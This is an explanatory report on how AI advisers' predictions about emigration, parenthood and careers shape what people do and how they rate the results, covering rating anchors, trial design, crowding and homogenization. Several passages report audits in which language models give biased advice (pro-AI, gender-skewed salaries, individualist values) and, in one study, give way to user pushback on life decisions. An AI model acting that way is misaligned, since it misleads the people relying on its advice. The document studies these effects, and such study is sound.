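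In the second experiment, people who saw the recommender's true prediction rated the show 0.13 above that prediction, and people who saw no number rated it 0.14 above. Showing the true prediction made almost no difference on average, although b was about 0.17. A number shifts people's ratings only when it differs from the rating they would have given anyway, so comparing people who saw a prediction with people who didn't can miss the effect.

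*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that ratings were very hard to correct once an anchor had affected them, probably because the effect varies so much between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when collecting ratings. An emigration adviser's three-year survey should therefore never display the original prediction.

### How far a sitcom can stand in for a child

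Some differences suggest that b is smaller for parenthood than for a sitcom. Participants rated the episode within minutes of seeing the number. A parent surveyed three years later has had far more evidence and may have forgotten the prediction.

Other differences point the opposite way. People who have seen hundreds of sitcoms know what a good one is like, whereas a first-time parent has no earlier child to compare with. People may also have to justify a life transition to others, and relatives may lend money because of a prediction about it, which is unlikely to happen with a sitcom or a film.

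A first date is a slightly better model of a life transition than a film is, because the other person may also have seen the forecast and behaved more warmly because of it. But a date lasts only an evening and rarely changes what either person cares about. None of these experiments could detect whether a prediction had changed someone's values.

The experiments support the claim that a displayed number can change a person's rating, at least for entertainment. A developer could reasonably use the experiments' values of b, roughly 0.2 to 0.35, to plan a study of emigrants or parents, but using them to correct real predictions would be a mistake.

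### Showing the number after the decision

To measure the effect for emigration, a developer can show the prediction to some nurses at random, withhold it from others, and compare their ratings later. If the developer randomises before they decide, the comparison fails. Suppose 1,000 nurses see a prediction of 8 and 1,000 see none. Of those who see none, 200 move and average 7. Of those who see the 8, the same number of equally keen nurses move and average 7.3, because the prediction helps them a little. But it also draws in 50 less keen nurses, who average 5.8. The 250 movers average:

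(200 × 7.3 + 50 × 5.8) / 250 = 7.0

The developer would conclude that the prediction had no effect on anyone's rating.

Randomising after people have committed avoids this problem. The nurses decide without seeing a predicted rating, and on their first day of work in Toronto a random half of them receive one. Randomising when they sign a contract would be too early, because a low prediction could still make someone cancel. Any difference between the two groups' later ratings, beyond chance, then comes from seeing the prediction. As with neutral advice, the developer has to follow up with nurses who go home early. It also has to keep the hidden predictions from employers and relatives, who would otherwise adjust their support to match.

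Because the experiment gives the prediction after the move, it misses any effect the prediction would have had beforehand, such as leading a parent to lend money. If family support matters most, the experiment probably misses the largest part of the effect.

#### Which numbers to show

The sitcom experiments suggest that showing different numbers to different groups is a better comparison than showing a number or hiding it. If most nurses already expect about 7, reading a 7 will change little even when b is large. The developer can vary the number without lying to anyone. If Portuguese nurses in Toronto average 7 and nurses in Ana's speciality average 8, both numbers are true, and the developer can randomise which one she sees. It should tell participants in advance that they will see only one of several relevant averages. Before showing them anything, it should also ask what rating they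 expect, to check whether the number has more effect on people whose expectations were further from it.

#### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. With a standard deviation of 2, the number of people needed per group is about 62.8 divided by the square of the difference. That comes to about 250 per group to detect a difference of half a point and about 1,570 to detect a fifth of a point.

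The smaller difference is the realistic target. If the two displayed numbers are a point apart and b is 0.2, the ratings will differ by 0.2. For the ratings to differ by half a point at the same b, the developer would have to show numbers 2.5 points apart, and two honestly calculated averages seldom differ by that much. If b were 0.35, as for the jokes, about 510 people per group would be enough.

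| Complication | People per group, to detect a fifth of a point |
|---|---|
| None | 1,570 |
| A third of the participants never answer the survey | 2,355 |
| The developer adjusts for an earlier rating that correlates at 0.5 with the later one | 1,180 |
| The developer randomises whole hospitals, with 20 nurses in each and 2% of the variation in ratings lying between hospitals | 2,170 |

The last row matters because nurses on the same ward will compare their numbers. A study that is too small can also be falsely reassuring. If two groups of 250 nurses have exactly the same average, the 95% interval still runs from −0.35 to 0.35, so b could be as large as it is for jokes.

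Recruiting enough people would be hard. In the earlier example, about 25 people a year moved after getting neutral advice, so finding even the 500 needed for a half-point study would take 20 years. The developer would need to recruit newly arrived nurses who never consulted the adviser, perhaps through hospitals that hire from abroad. These nurses may care less about a predicted rating than people who sought one out.

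Discouraging predictions are also hard to study. Once Ana has moved, seeing a low number can no longer help her decide and may spoil her first year. This applies even more to a new parent who reads that people like her tend to be unhappy. An ethical study would probably show participants only average or encouraging numbers, so the developer would learn little about how discouraging predictions come true.

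### Looking for influence in a stream of arrivals

Another approach is to look at who arrives next instead of what people report. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a method for data streams in which nobody knows beforehand whether predictions have any influence. Standard methods can detect a change in the data but not whether the model or something else, such as rising rents, caused it.

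The CheckerBoard method divides arrivals into groups by some feature, such as age. It gives alternate groups opposite predictions, regardless of their real prospects, and swaps the predictions after a fixed number of arrivals. If a prediction attracts more people like those who received it, a group should grow while it receives that prediction and stop growing when it doesn't. The method compares the first and last 100 arrivals in each period between swaps and tests the changes statistically. Because every group gets both predictions, lasting differences between the groups affect the result less.

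Gower-Winter and colleagues tested their detection method mainly on simulated streams of 100,000 arrivals. It detected influence more often when the influence was stronger and the periods were longer, and less often when the ordinary model handled more of the arrivals. When the predictions had no influence, it falsely reported influence in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings, although the significance threshold was 1%.

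At 1,000 nurses a year, reaching 100,000 arrivals would take a century. A national employment service might see that many clients in a year, but it could hardly give them arbitrary predictions about their careers. It could still use swapping, for example by switching regions between two honest ways of presenting a forecast every few months and recording which clients come back. This might show that older clients were giving up on the service, but it would not show whether a forecast had changed how anyone rated a new career.

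### Whether a later rating is a measurement

These methods and experiments leave open what a rating is. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, argues that people also interpret and organise their experience when they report on their own mental state. An AI system's inference about someone may change their underlying state, how they understand and report it, the words and behaviour that others observe, or how institutions treat them. Later agreement with the inference could come from any of these changes, or from the inference having been correct initially.

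King and Mertens draw a similar distinction with two teachers who expect a pupil to succeed. One sets harder exercises, so the pupil learns more, while the other only marks the pupil's essays more generously. When Ana rates her own life in a survey, she is both pupil and teacher, so we can't tell from one rating whether the prediction changed her life or how she rates it.

A third group in the experiment could help separate them. These nurses would see the prediction only on the survey page, three years after arriving. If their ratings shifted as much as those of nurses who saw it on their first day, the prediction would probably be affecting how nurses mark the survey. Only in this case does it make sense to show the prediction in the survey, and the developer should keep those ratings out of the training data. Adding the group would take another 1,570 people.

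The developer could also ask nurses about their mood at random moments, check whether they renew their contracts, and interview a friend of each nurse who has not seen the prediction. Kim recommends using assessors who don't know what the system inferred, and warns that a new questionnaire is not independent evidence if the person has spent weeks interpreting themselves with the AI's help. If Ana's rating rises but her mood and intention to stay don't, the prediction has probably changed only how she reports her life.

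Even then, the rating may not be wrong. If it is meant to record a feeling that exists whether or not anyone asks, the part due to the prediction is an error that the developer should remove. But a rating of one's whole life may be more like a judgment that Ana reaches by weighing her memories and what other people, and the adviser, have told her. On that view, there is no more accurate rating to recover. Whether an adviser should count value that its own advice created is a question about its aims, but on either view Ana's 7 doesn't independently confirm the prediction. For independent evidence, the developer should set aside some reports from nurses who weren't shown a prediction.

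Ana may also use the scale differently after the move, which psychologists call response shift. Her 7 in Toronto may mean something different from her 7 in Porto because she now cares about different things. The developer could ask her to rate both lives in the same survey, so that she judges both by the same values. But those would be her new values, as Paul says of parents.

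## Estimating effects on people who never asked for advice

Ana's life in Toronto also depends on how many other nurses move there. If a few go, hospitals compete for them and rents stay the same. If thousands go, they compete with one another for permanent posts and flats, though they also find more people from home when they arrive. So a prediction of 7 could be right if only Ana receives it but wrong once an adviser has given it to everyone like her. A trial that compares people who received advice with people who didn't will miss this, because the comparison is valid only if one person's advice doesn't affect anyone else's life.

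### Good prospects that draw a crowd

Engineers' pay is a classic example of crowding. Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) models a market in which good pay attracts students who only start work some years later. The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* starts with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumped, but training new ones took time, so pay rose. In the model, high pay draws more students into engineering, and about four years later they enter the market and push pay down. Enrolment then falls, and after another four years employers complain of shortages again.

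Suppose that 100,000 engineers earn $100,000 each, and every extra 1,000 engineers lower everyone's pay by $800. Students expect today's pay to last, and the workforce four years later, in thousands, equals today's pay in thousands of dollars. A new space programme then raises what employers will pay by $18,000:

pay = 198 − 0.8 × engineers (both in thousands)

| Year | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
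| 0 | 100,000 | $118,000 |
| 4 | 118,000 | $103,600 |
| 8 | 103,600 | $115,100 |
| 12 | 115,100 | $105,900 |
| 16 | 105,900 | $113,300 |

Students who enrol in year 0 expect to earn $118,000 but earn $103,600, and pay eventually settles at $110,000. The forecast would have been correct for a single student who noticed the high pay when nobody else did, but it is $14,400 too high for each student when many enrol at once.

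A career adviser that predicted pay from the latest graduates' salaries would produce the same cycle. Its forecasts would be self-defeating (b = −0.8) unless the developer started with the stable forecast of $110,000.

A later thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market*, replicated Freeman's model for 1948–1972 and extended it to 1986. The model tracked enrolment accurately, and one of the main influences was how engineers' starting salaries compared with other graduates' incomes. This is good evidence that students respond to pay, though an adviser's forecast might sway them more or less than the salaries themselves.

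### What happened when Denmark advised more people

The best evidence on crowded advice comes from a trial that Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*. It covered 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark in March 2019, who had to log in to an official website at least once a week. One group saw the number of vacancies near them in the occupations they had listed. Another saw up to three alternative occupations that unemployed people with similar backgrounds had often moved into. A third group saw both, and the control group saw general information about the site.

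The researchers first randomly assigned each of Denmark's 98 municipalities a share of job seekers to advise: none in ten, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44. They then chose at random which job seekers in each municipality would get the advice. Since people look for work across municipal borders, they calculated the share advised in each person's own municipality and its neighbours together.

The table compares advised people's earnings over the following year with those of unadvised people in similar regions. The gaps are percentages of average earnings in the trial.

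| Share of job seekers advised | Alternative occupations | Number of vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | +8.7% | +8.5% |
| 50% to 75% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Over 75% | −1.4% | −0.5% |

The gains are clear in the first row, where few people had the advice, but neither type of advice had a detectable benefit in the last row, where nearly everyone had it. When the researchers ignored the regions and compared all advised people with all controls, advice about vacancies raised a year's earnings by 1.9%, and advice about other occupations had no significant effect. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have concluded that the advice was slightly useful at best, and would have missed how much it helped when few people had it.

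Crowding among the advised seems to explain this. People with similar profiles received similar suggestions, and where many people received advice, those people applied to occupations with more applicants per vacancy. Unadvised people did not lose out. Their earnings rose by about 0.5% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share advised, perhaps because their competitors had gone elsewhere, but the evidence for a rise is weak (p = 0.079). As a check, the researchers looked at people who had been unemployed a year before the trial and found no link between their earnings and the shares later assigned.

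The estimates for advice about other occupations also give a rough idea of the best share to advise. Compared with a region where nobody has advice, an advised person gains 18,412 − 18,283 × share in Danish kroner, and an unadvised person gains 7,915 × share. Weighting the two groups by their size gives:

average gain = 26,327 × share − 26,198 × share²

The average gain peaks at about 6,600 kroner, or 4.5% of earnings, when half of job seekers get advice, and is almost nothing when all of them do. Even if the unadvised gained nothing, the best share to advise would still be about half. But this calculation assumes that the effects change in a straight line with the share advised, and no region in the trial reached 100%. Another country or another kind of advice would have a different best share.

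An employment service that can usefully advise only some of its clients has to choose which ones. Altmann and colleagues found that suggesting other occupations mostly helped people whose own occupations had few vacancies. Their working hours rose about four times as much as those of people with better prospects.

### Why a Swedish trial found little crowding

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested personal recommendations on Sweden's largest job board and found much less crowding. Their recommender showed job seekers the vacancies that people with similar click histories had viewed. The trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and included 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. A random half of the users saw recommendations, and a random half of the vacancies could appear in them. For the last five months, the recommendations also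 excluded the vacancies in half of the local labour markets outside Stockholm.

Recommendations raised the share of registered job seekers who found work by 0.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 60.5%. To look for crowding, the researchers studied users who saw no recommendations. These users were 1.5% less likely to be hired for a job that the system was recommending to other people than for a similar job that it was not. This had little effect on the overall result. The comparison between whole markets also showed no significant harm to vacancies that the system left out. An undated abstract of the same study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, gives a slightly smaller employment gain and also reports limited congestion.

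The design of the recommender probably explains some of the difference from Denmark. Swedish users each received their own list of specific vacancies, and the researchers removed any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the previous month, about 15% of the most popular. The Danish site pointed people with similar profiles to the same few occupations. The Swedish recommendations also raised applications to a recommended vacancy by only about 2%, which leaves little room for crowding. Since half of the users saw no recommendations, the trial could not show what would happen if everyone saw them.

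An adviser that tells most Portuguese nurses to consider Toronto is much closer to the Danish system than to the Swedish one.

### When other people's choices make a path easier

Some transitions become more attractive as more people make them. The first Portuguese nurse on a Toronto ward has to work out alone how to register, rent a flat and get through the winter, but later arrivals can ask the nurses who came before them. Each move makes the next one easier and less risky. Migration researchers call this process cumulative causation.

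This can cause an adviser to miss a good option. Suppose emigrants average 4.8 when 50 Portuguese nurses work in Toronto, and the average rises by 0.5 for every further 100. An adviser that recommends moving only when the average is above 5 discourages everyone. If the developer gives neutral advice to a few nurses chosen at random and 22 more go, the average rises to about 4.9, which seems to confirm the decision. But if 400 more had gone instead of 22, they would have averaged 6.8. Randomising a few individuals cannot reveal this, because they still arrive in a city with few other Portuguese nurses.

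Friends may influence the timing of births in a similar way. A friend with a baby can offer advice, second-hand clothes and company on weekday mornings, and may also make parenthood seem like the normal next step. This influence is hard to measure because friends often live in similar circumstances. Two nurses may both have a first child at 32 because their hospital gave them both permanent contracts at 31. Randomly offering some people an AI adviser would allow a better test. If friends of people who received the offer had children sooner than friends of people who did not, the similarity between friends could not explain the difference.

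Changing the number of parents also changes how other people live. If more nurses on a ward have children, managers may introduce shifts that fit school hours, and nurses without children may end up working more weekends. If fewer people have children, a local school may close, and the remaining parents may have less influence over how the council spends its money. People's social standing can change too. Where nearly everyone has children, a childless person may have to keep explaining why, and that pressure probably eases as more people remain childless. All this is inference, since the job-search trials recorded work and earnings, not respect or support, and they do not show how large such effects would be or even which group would gain.

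These effects can still mislead a developer. Suppose nurses with and without children both rate their lives at 7 on average. More nurses then become parents, and the childless nurses' average falls to 6.6 because they take over the new parents' weekend shifts. A developer who uses the childless nurses as a comparison group would conclude that parenthood now adds 0.4 points, even though parents still average 7.

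### Varying the share of people advised

An ordinary trial can also miss people who copy their friends. Suppose an operator offers an AI adviser to 1,000 of 2,000 nurses, and 30 more nurses emigrate as a result. Six of their friends then follow them, three from the group offered the adviser and three from the group that wasn't. The first group now has 33 extra movers and the second has 3, so the operator reports an effect of 30, but the adviser has led 36 people to move. When people who take the advice crowd each other out, the mistake is usually the opposite, because a small trial shows large benefits that vanish when everyone has the advice.

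An operator can detect both problems by randomising in two stages, as the Danish researchers did. It assigns each region or network a different share of people to advise, including some with none, and then picks individuals at random within it. This allows three comparisons:

- Advised and unadvised people in the same region show what advice does for one person, given how many others have it.
- Unadvised people in regions with some advice and in regions with none show the effect on those who never received it.
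- Advised people in regions with low and high shares show whether the advice loses or gains value as it spreads.

The operator needs outcomes for everyone in the region, including people who have never heard of the adviser. Altmann and colleagues were able to use national employment registers. To study emigration, the operator would also have to survey the staff of Ana's old ward and the nurses already working in Toronto.

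The groups have to match the way the effect spreads. Municipalities suit studies of competition for local jobs, but hospital wards or groups of friends would suit studies of births better. Emigration is harder to study because people from different groups can move to the same place. If an operator advises many nurses in Porto and few in Lisbon, both groups may compete for the same Toronto flats, and comparing them will not reveal the crowding. The operator would also have to vary which destinations the adviser recommends, much as the Swedish trial randomised vacancies as well as users.

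The number of groups compared matters more than the number of people in them. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) tested a new recommender on Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts. For a month it was the default in the prefecture of Aomori, while neighbouring Iwate kept the old one. They found that matches between workers and shifts rose in Aomori, after allowing for lasting differences between the two prefectures. But with only one prefecture on each side, something else that happened in Aomori that month, such as a new warehouse opening, could have caused the same rise.

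A trial also has to last long enough. The Danish researchers followed people for a year, but crowding among engineers takes about four years to appear. Over a longer period, employers may create more jobs in response to the extra applicants, which could ease the crowding.

### Advisers that spread people out

An operator that expects crowding can limit how many people it sends down each path. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for New York's high school admissions, in which students rank programmes and a central algorithm assigns places. The researchers wanted to recommend nearby, high-performing programmes to students whose middle schools rarely sent anyone there. They considered only programmes where the student had at least a 99% predicted chance of a place, but that prediction assumed other students would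 apply as usual.

They used past applications to cap how many students the system could point to each programme, then shared out the recommendations so that as many students as possible got at least one. The three approaches, simulated with 20% of students following a recommendation, compared as follows.

| Approach | Students who receive a recommendation | Accepted, of those whose application is considered | Students placed in a recommended programme |
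|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps, with recommendations spread widely | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The last approach placed the most students, but it gave recommendations to 1,613 fewer students than the approach without caps. Those students missed a suggestion that would have been good advice if few others had received it. Without caps, students with only one suitable programme nearby did worst, and 51.6% of those who followed the advice got in. The caps raised this to 76.2%.

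Chiang and colleagues then tested the system in the 2025–26 admissions round, with 444 students who received recommendations by email and 822 who did not. Of the students who received the emails, 16.4% ranked a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the controls ranked one that the system would have recommended to them. Chance could plausibly explain the difference in how many got a place in such a programme, which was 5.6% of the emailed students and 3.3% of the controls (p = 0.071). No recommended programme rejected a student who had received the emails. The trial shows that people follow the recommendations, but too few students took part to make crowding likely, so it did not test whether the caps would work at full scale.

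Caps also depend on forecasts of what other people will do. When the researchers recalculated them with the next year's applicants, the caps for 4 of the 15 programmes fell to zero. The system is designed to preserve the chances only of students who were very likely to get a place, so others may lose theirs to students who followed a recommendation. Some of the people who lose out will never have received any advice. Better advice also can't create places. Even if every student followed the recommendations, the 15 programmes could safely take only 873 of the 4,982 eligible students.

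Other systems also aim for the best overall result. In a trial with about 800,000 people, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) recommended French employers to job seekers to maximise total employment, and job finding rose by 1% for short-term contracts (*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*). In simulations of the Timee platform, Sekiya and colleagues raised the share of workers who found a shift from 57.6% to 70.0% by showing popular listings with few openings less often and listings that still needed workers more often. *ReCon* (2023) trains a job recommender both to spread vacancies more evenly and to match people's preferences, so a developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

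Advice that spreads people across destinations can leave an individual only slightly worse off. Suppose 300 nurses want to emigrate. Toronto can absorb 100 of them at an average rating of 7, but if all 300 go, the average falls to 6. In Dublin the average would be 6.8 however many go. If the adviser sends 100 to Toronto and 200 to Dublin, the overall average is about 6.87. The nurses in Dublin average 0.2 points less than those in Toronto, but 0.8 more than if all 300 had gone to Toronto.

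Ana may still object if the adviser sends her to Dublin without saying why. An operator could show her how crowded each option is and let her choose. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports field experiments in which a job platform told people which vacancies had few or no applicants, and applications to those vacancies rose by 0.9% to 6.4%. Showing this information is much gentler than imposing a cap, and it may not be enough when thousands of people want the same thing.

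Capping how many people an adviser encourages makes sense only where someone can count the places, as when a hospital knows how many nurses it can hire. Nobody can say how many people in a town should become parents, and an adviser that rationed encouragement to have children would be setting population policy.

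## Testing whether different people are sent down the same path

Even if Toronto could absorb every nurse who wanted to come, an adviser that sent them all there could still do harm. Later nurses would have fewer examples of other lives to learn from, and if the advice was wrong, everyone would make the same mistake. An auditor can look for this homogenization by studying the advice, which takes days, or the paths people take, which takes years. Researchers have mostly studied the advice.

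### What chatbots favour

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each has two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it (fulfilment and stability in this example), and the researchers grouped the 2,288 different labels under four headings, which amount to growth, achievement, security and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to pick one option in every dilemma, without explaining why.

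All three models chose options that stood for connection least often, and favored growth over both connection and security. Swapping the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so their order does not explain the pattern. But the results do not compare the models' choices with people's, so the posters might have had the same preferences. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a chatbot can normally ask someone what matters to them first.

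*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) adds a comparison between AI advice and people's own attitudes. One of its ten dilemmas is close to Ana's. An eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, the ageing parents say they will be fine but are visibly struggling, and the wider family thinks the eldest should stay. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the dilemmas for people from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the answers scored 0.76 points higher than attitudes in the same country, as measured by the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Answers leaned individualist on eight of the ten dilemmas, including the eldest child's. Japan was the only country where the answers were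 less individualist than the surveyed attitudes.

The size of these gaps is doubtful. Some national averages are exactly 1.00 or 5.00 on the five-point scale, which would require everyone surveyed in that country to have given the same extreme answer, so the conversion to the scale probably exaggerated the differences between countries. The scores of the models' answers are more informative here because they don't depend on the survey. When the question was in English and named the person's country, the average score ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. So the models adjusted their advice, but it stayed on the individualist side of neutral for all nine countries tested this way.

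A chatbot may also influence people without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers instructed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people reason about a dilemma without advocating values or settling it. They report that talking with the models still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns.

Some audits looked at particular paths instead of values. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their top five suggestions on what to study, which career to follow, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. The 100 prompts did not mention AI. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists, including nearly all of those about study and 61% of those about careers, and it usually came first when it did. Nobody can say how often such options ought to appear, so the results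 show that they are prominent in the models' advice, but not necessarily that the advice is wrong.

The same researchers found clearer errors in the models' salary estimates. They matched 1,002 AI jobs in US labour records with 1,002 similar jobs outside AI. The models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%, whereas AI jobs in the matched pairs paid 2.7% more. The benchmark was the standard wage for the job rather than each worker's pay, but that should affect both groups alike. Someone relying on the models to decide whether to retrain would therefore overestimate what AI work pays compared with the alternative.

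Biased advice can also send groups down different paths. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 queries about negotiating a job offer to models from four companies, changing the candidate's gender but not the qualifications. In the larger of their two studies, every model recommended a higher salary for men, by between $1,594 and $15,915. The models gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and relocation assistance and company shares higher priority for men. These differences closely followed 500 US adults' ratings of which terms suit a breadwinner and which a caregiver. An adviser with this bias might make women more alike and men more alike while widening the gap between the two groups.

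In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) asked models 100 questions, including 20 each about having children, moving and quitting a job. After a model answered, they pushed back, for example by saying that they didn't want to make the change and asking the model to agree. Some models moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time. The study measured caution and resistance to pressure, not whether the models leaned for or against having a child, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

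This kind of agreement works against homogenization. If Ana leans towards Toronto and a colleague leans towards Porto, a chatbot that agrees with both leaves them on different paths, though neither has learned much. A model's own preferences probably have the most influence on people who are undecided or say little about themselves. Most of these audits tested that situation, since their prompts gave few details about what the person wanted. A developer auditing its own adviser should therefore include people who clearly state conflicting wishes, and check whether the first recommendation changes with those wishes.

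### How retraining could narrow choice further

A biased answer affects the people who read it, and if the developer then trains on their choices, the next version may be more biased. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated 100 users. In each round, ten new items were added to a catalogue and each user chose one item from it. Each item had a fixed benefit for each user, who could judge most but not all of it in advance. Users chose based on that judgement and the item's position in a recommended list.

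In one version of the simulation, the recommender trained once, on 50 rounds of choices people made without it, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90, using choices it had influenced. The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users chose divided by the number that either chose. If each has chosen 50 items and 20 are the same, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. They compared each index with its value under an ideal recommender that had exact information on how much each user would benefit from each item.

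When the recommender was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than they would have been under the ideal recommender, but the difference faded. With repeated retraining, every system except one that recommended at random made similar users more alike than the ideal recommender would have, and this gap kept growing without a matching gain in benefit. Users who became most like their nearest neighbour also tended to benefit less. Pairs of users picked at random became more alike too, most of all when the recommender ranked items by popularity.

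Retraining does not always have this effect. Suppose 1,000 nurses consider a change each year, and without advice 40% would move abroad, 35% would stay where they are and 25% would leave nursing. An adviser that recommended each path as often as last year's nurses took it would not change the shares. But recommenders usually put the most likely option first, which makes popular options more popular. Suppose the adviser recommends paths in proportion to the squares of last year's shares, and half of the nurses follow it while the rest choose as they would have without advice. In the first year it recommends moving abroad to 46% of them, so 43% go. After three years the shares are 49%, 34% and 17%, and after six years they are 55%, 29% and 16%.

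This result depends on half of the nurses following the adviser. In the earlier example, 30% of people consulted an adviser and it changed the decisions of a tenth of them, or 3% of the total. If the adviser changed only 3% of the nurses' decisions, the share moving abroad would stay at about 40% however often the developer retrained it. The strength of the adviser's effect on each person, which an operator can measure by assigning access by lottery, therefore matters more than the number of retrainings.

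The loop could also work by changing what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a person's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall each time the system shows it. The paper calls the loop degenerate if interests can drift arbitrarily far from where they began. In one version, each round multiplies the interest by a fixed factor and adds a constant. If the factor is above 1, the interest moves further and further from its starting point, as the predictions did in the example with a feedback coefficient of 1.2.

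When interests reinforce themselves like this, Jiang and colleagues argue, they degenerate fastest under a perfectly accurate recommender that always shows a person's current favourites. In a simulation with 100 items, two standard learning algorithms soon narrowed both what the user saw and what she liked to the five most strongly reinforced items. Adding randomness usually slowed the degeneration, but even random recommendations led to it in the end. Their remedy was to keep adding new items and limit how often any one appeared. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, similarly proved that if users drift towards what a common type of recommender shows them, the users and the recommender never settle at a stable point.

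These models describe a system that influences one person thousands of times. They hardly apply to a nurse who asks a single question about Toronto, but they may be relevant if she consults an AI adviser every week about what kind of life she wants.

### When recommendations widen choice

Recommendations can also show people paths they would have missed, as the New York admissions emails and the Danish job website were designed to do. Evidence from online platforms is mixed. In some experiments reviewed in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), recommendations led individuals to explore more while total demand concentrated on fewer items. In others, recommendations narrowed what people listened to. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) concludes from recent large field experiments that the result depends heavily on the recommender's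 design.

To see why results differ, Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of choices from real data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. They tested eight recommenders, retraining each one monthly, and varied adoption, the share of choices that came from the recommender's suggestions. In the Amazon simulation, one recommender raised the concentration of purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, on a scale where 0 means every item sells equally and values near 1 mean a few items account for nearly all sales. Three of the eight more than doubled the average overlap between users there. In the music simulation, overlap rose by 15% at most, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

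Simulated users who followed more recommendations generally made more varied choices than those who followed fewer, especially in music. But each person's choices became less varied over time at every level of adoption, even when users followed no recommendations, so their own habits must have caused some of the narrowing. These findings concern repeated purchases. People buy coffee every week but have a first child only once, so for a life transition, variety for one person means variety in the options she considers.

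*The Basic B*** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personalisation stops a chatbot giving everyone the same answer. For 1,000 Facebook users, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the person already followed, either with a profile of the person's tastes or with no information about them. Without the profile, its choices were more mainstream than a random pick from the same pairs. The profile reduced this effect by more than half, but the choices then covered a narrower range of topics for each person. An adviser personalised in this way might treat Ana less like an average nurse but offer her only what she already likes.

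Matz and colleagues also asked 348 people to pick films, books or podcasts themselves from a catalogue. Their picks were almost equally varied and unusual whether ChatGPT had sorted the catalogue or it was in random order. Letting a generic AI agent choose for them made the picks far more mainstream. This suggests that, at least for everyday tastes, the danger is greater when people ask an adviser to decide than when they ask it for a list.

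An adviser can also add an option that wasn't on the person's list. In the MIT trial, a fifth of those who met an older self living out an invented third option chose that option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that people judging moral dilemmas preferred a compromise or a reframed alternative to the original options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The 15 language models in the study chose such alternatives 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of alternatives were for different dilemmas, so GPT-5's may simply have been better. But if models prefer options that another model wrote, an adviser that both invents and ranks options could steer many people towards similar third options.

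### Putting a number on variety

To know whether an adviser widens or narrows choice overall, an operator has to measure how people spread across paths. A common measure is entropy:

entropy = −(sum over all paths of share × log₂ share)

Entropy is zero when everyone takes the same path and largest when people split evenly among the paths. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the *effective number of paths*, the number of equally popular paths that would produce the same entropy.

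If the nurses' shares move from 40%, 35% and 25% to 60%, 30% and 10%, the entropy falls from 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.50 = 1.56 bits to 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (abroad, stay, leave nursing) | 40%, 35%, 25% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Entropy | 1.56 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Effective number of paths | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Chance that two random nurses took the same path | 34.5% | 46% |

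The last row is the sum of the squared shares. When everybody makes a single choice, it also equals the average Jaccard index of random pairs, because each pair then scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't.

Rents or wages could cause the same shift, so the operator should compare the two groups from its access lottery rather than the years before and after launch. With 100 nurses in each group, chance typically moves the difference in entropy by about 0.09 bits, so a fall of 0.26 would be unlikely to be chance alone. A smaller fall is more realistic for an adviser that changes few minds, and detecting one would take much larger groups.

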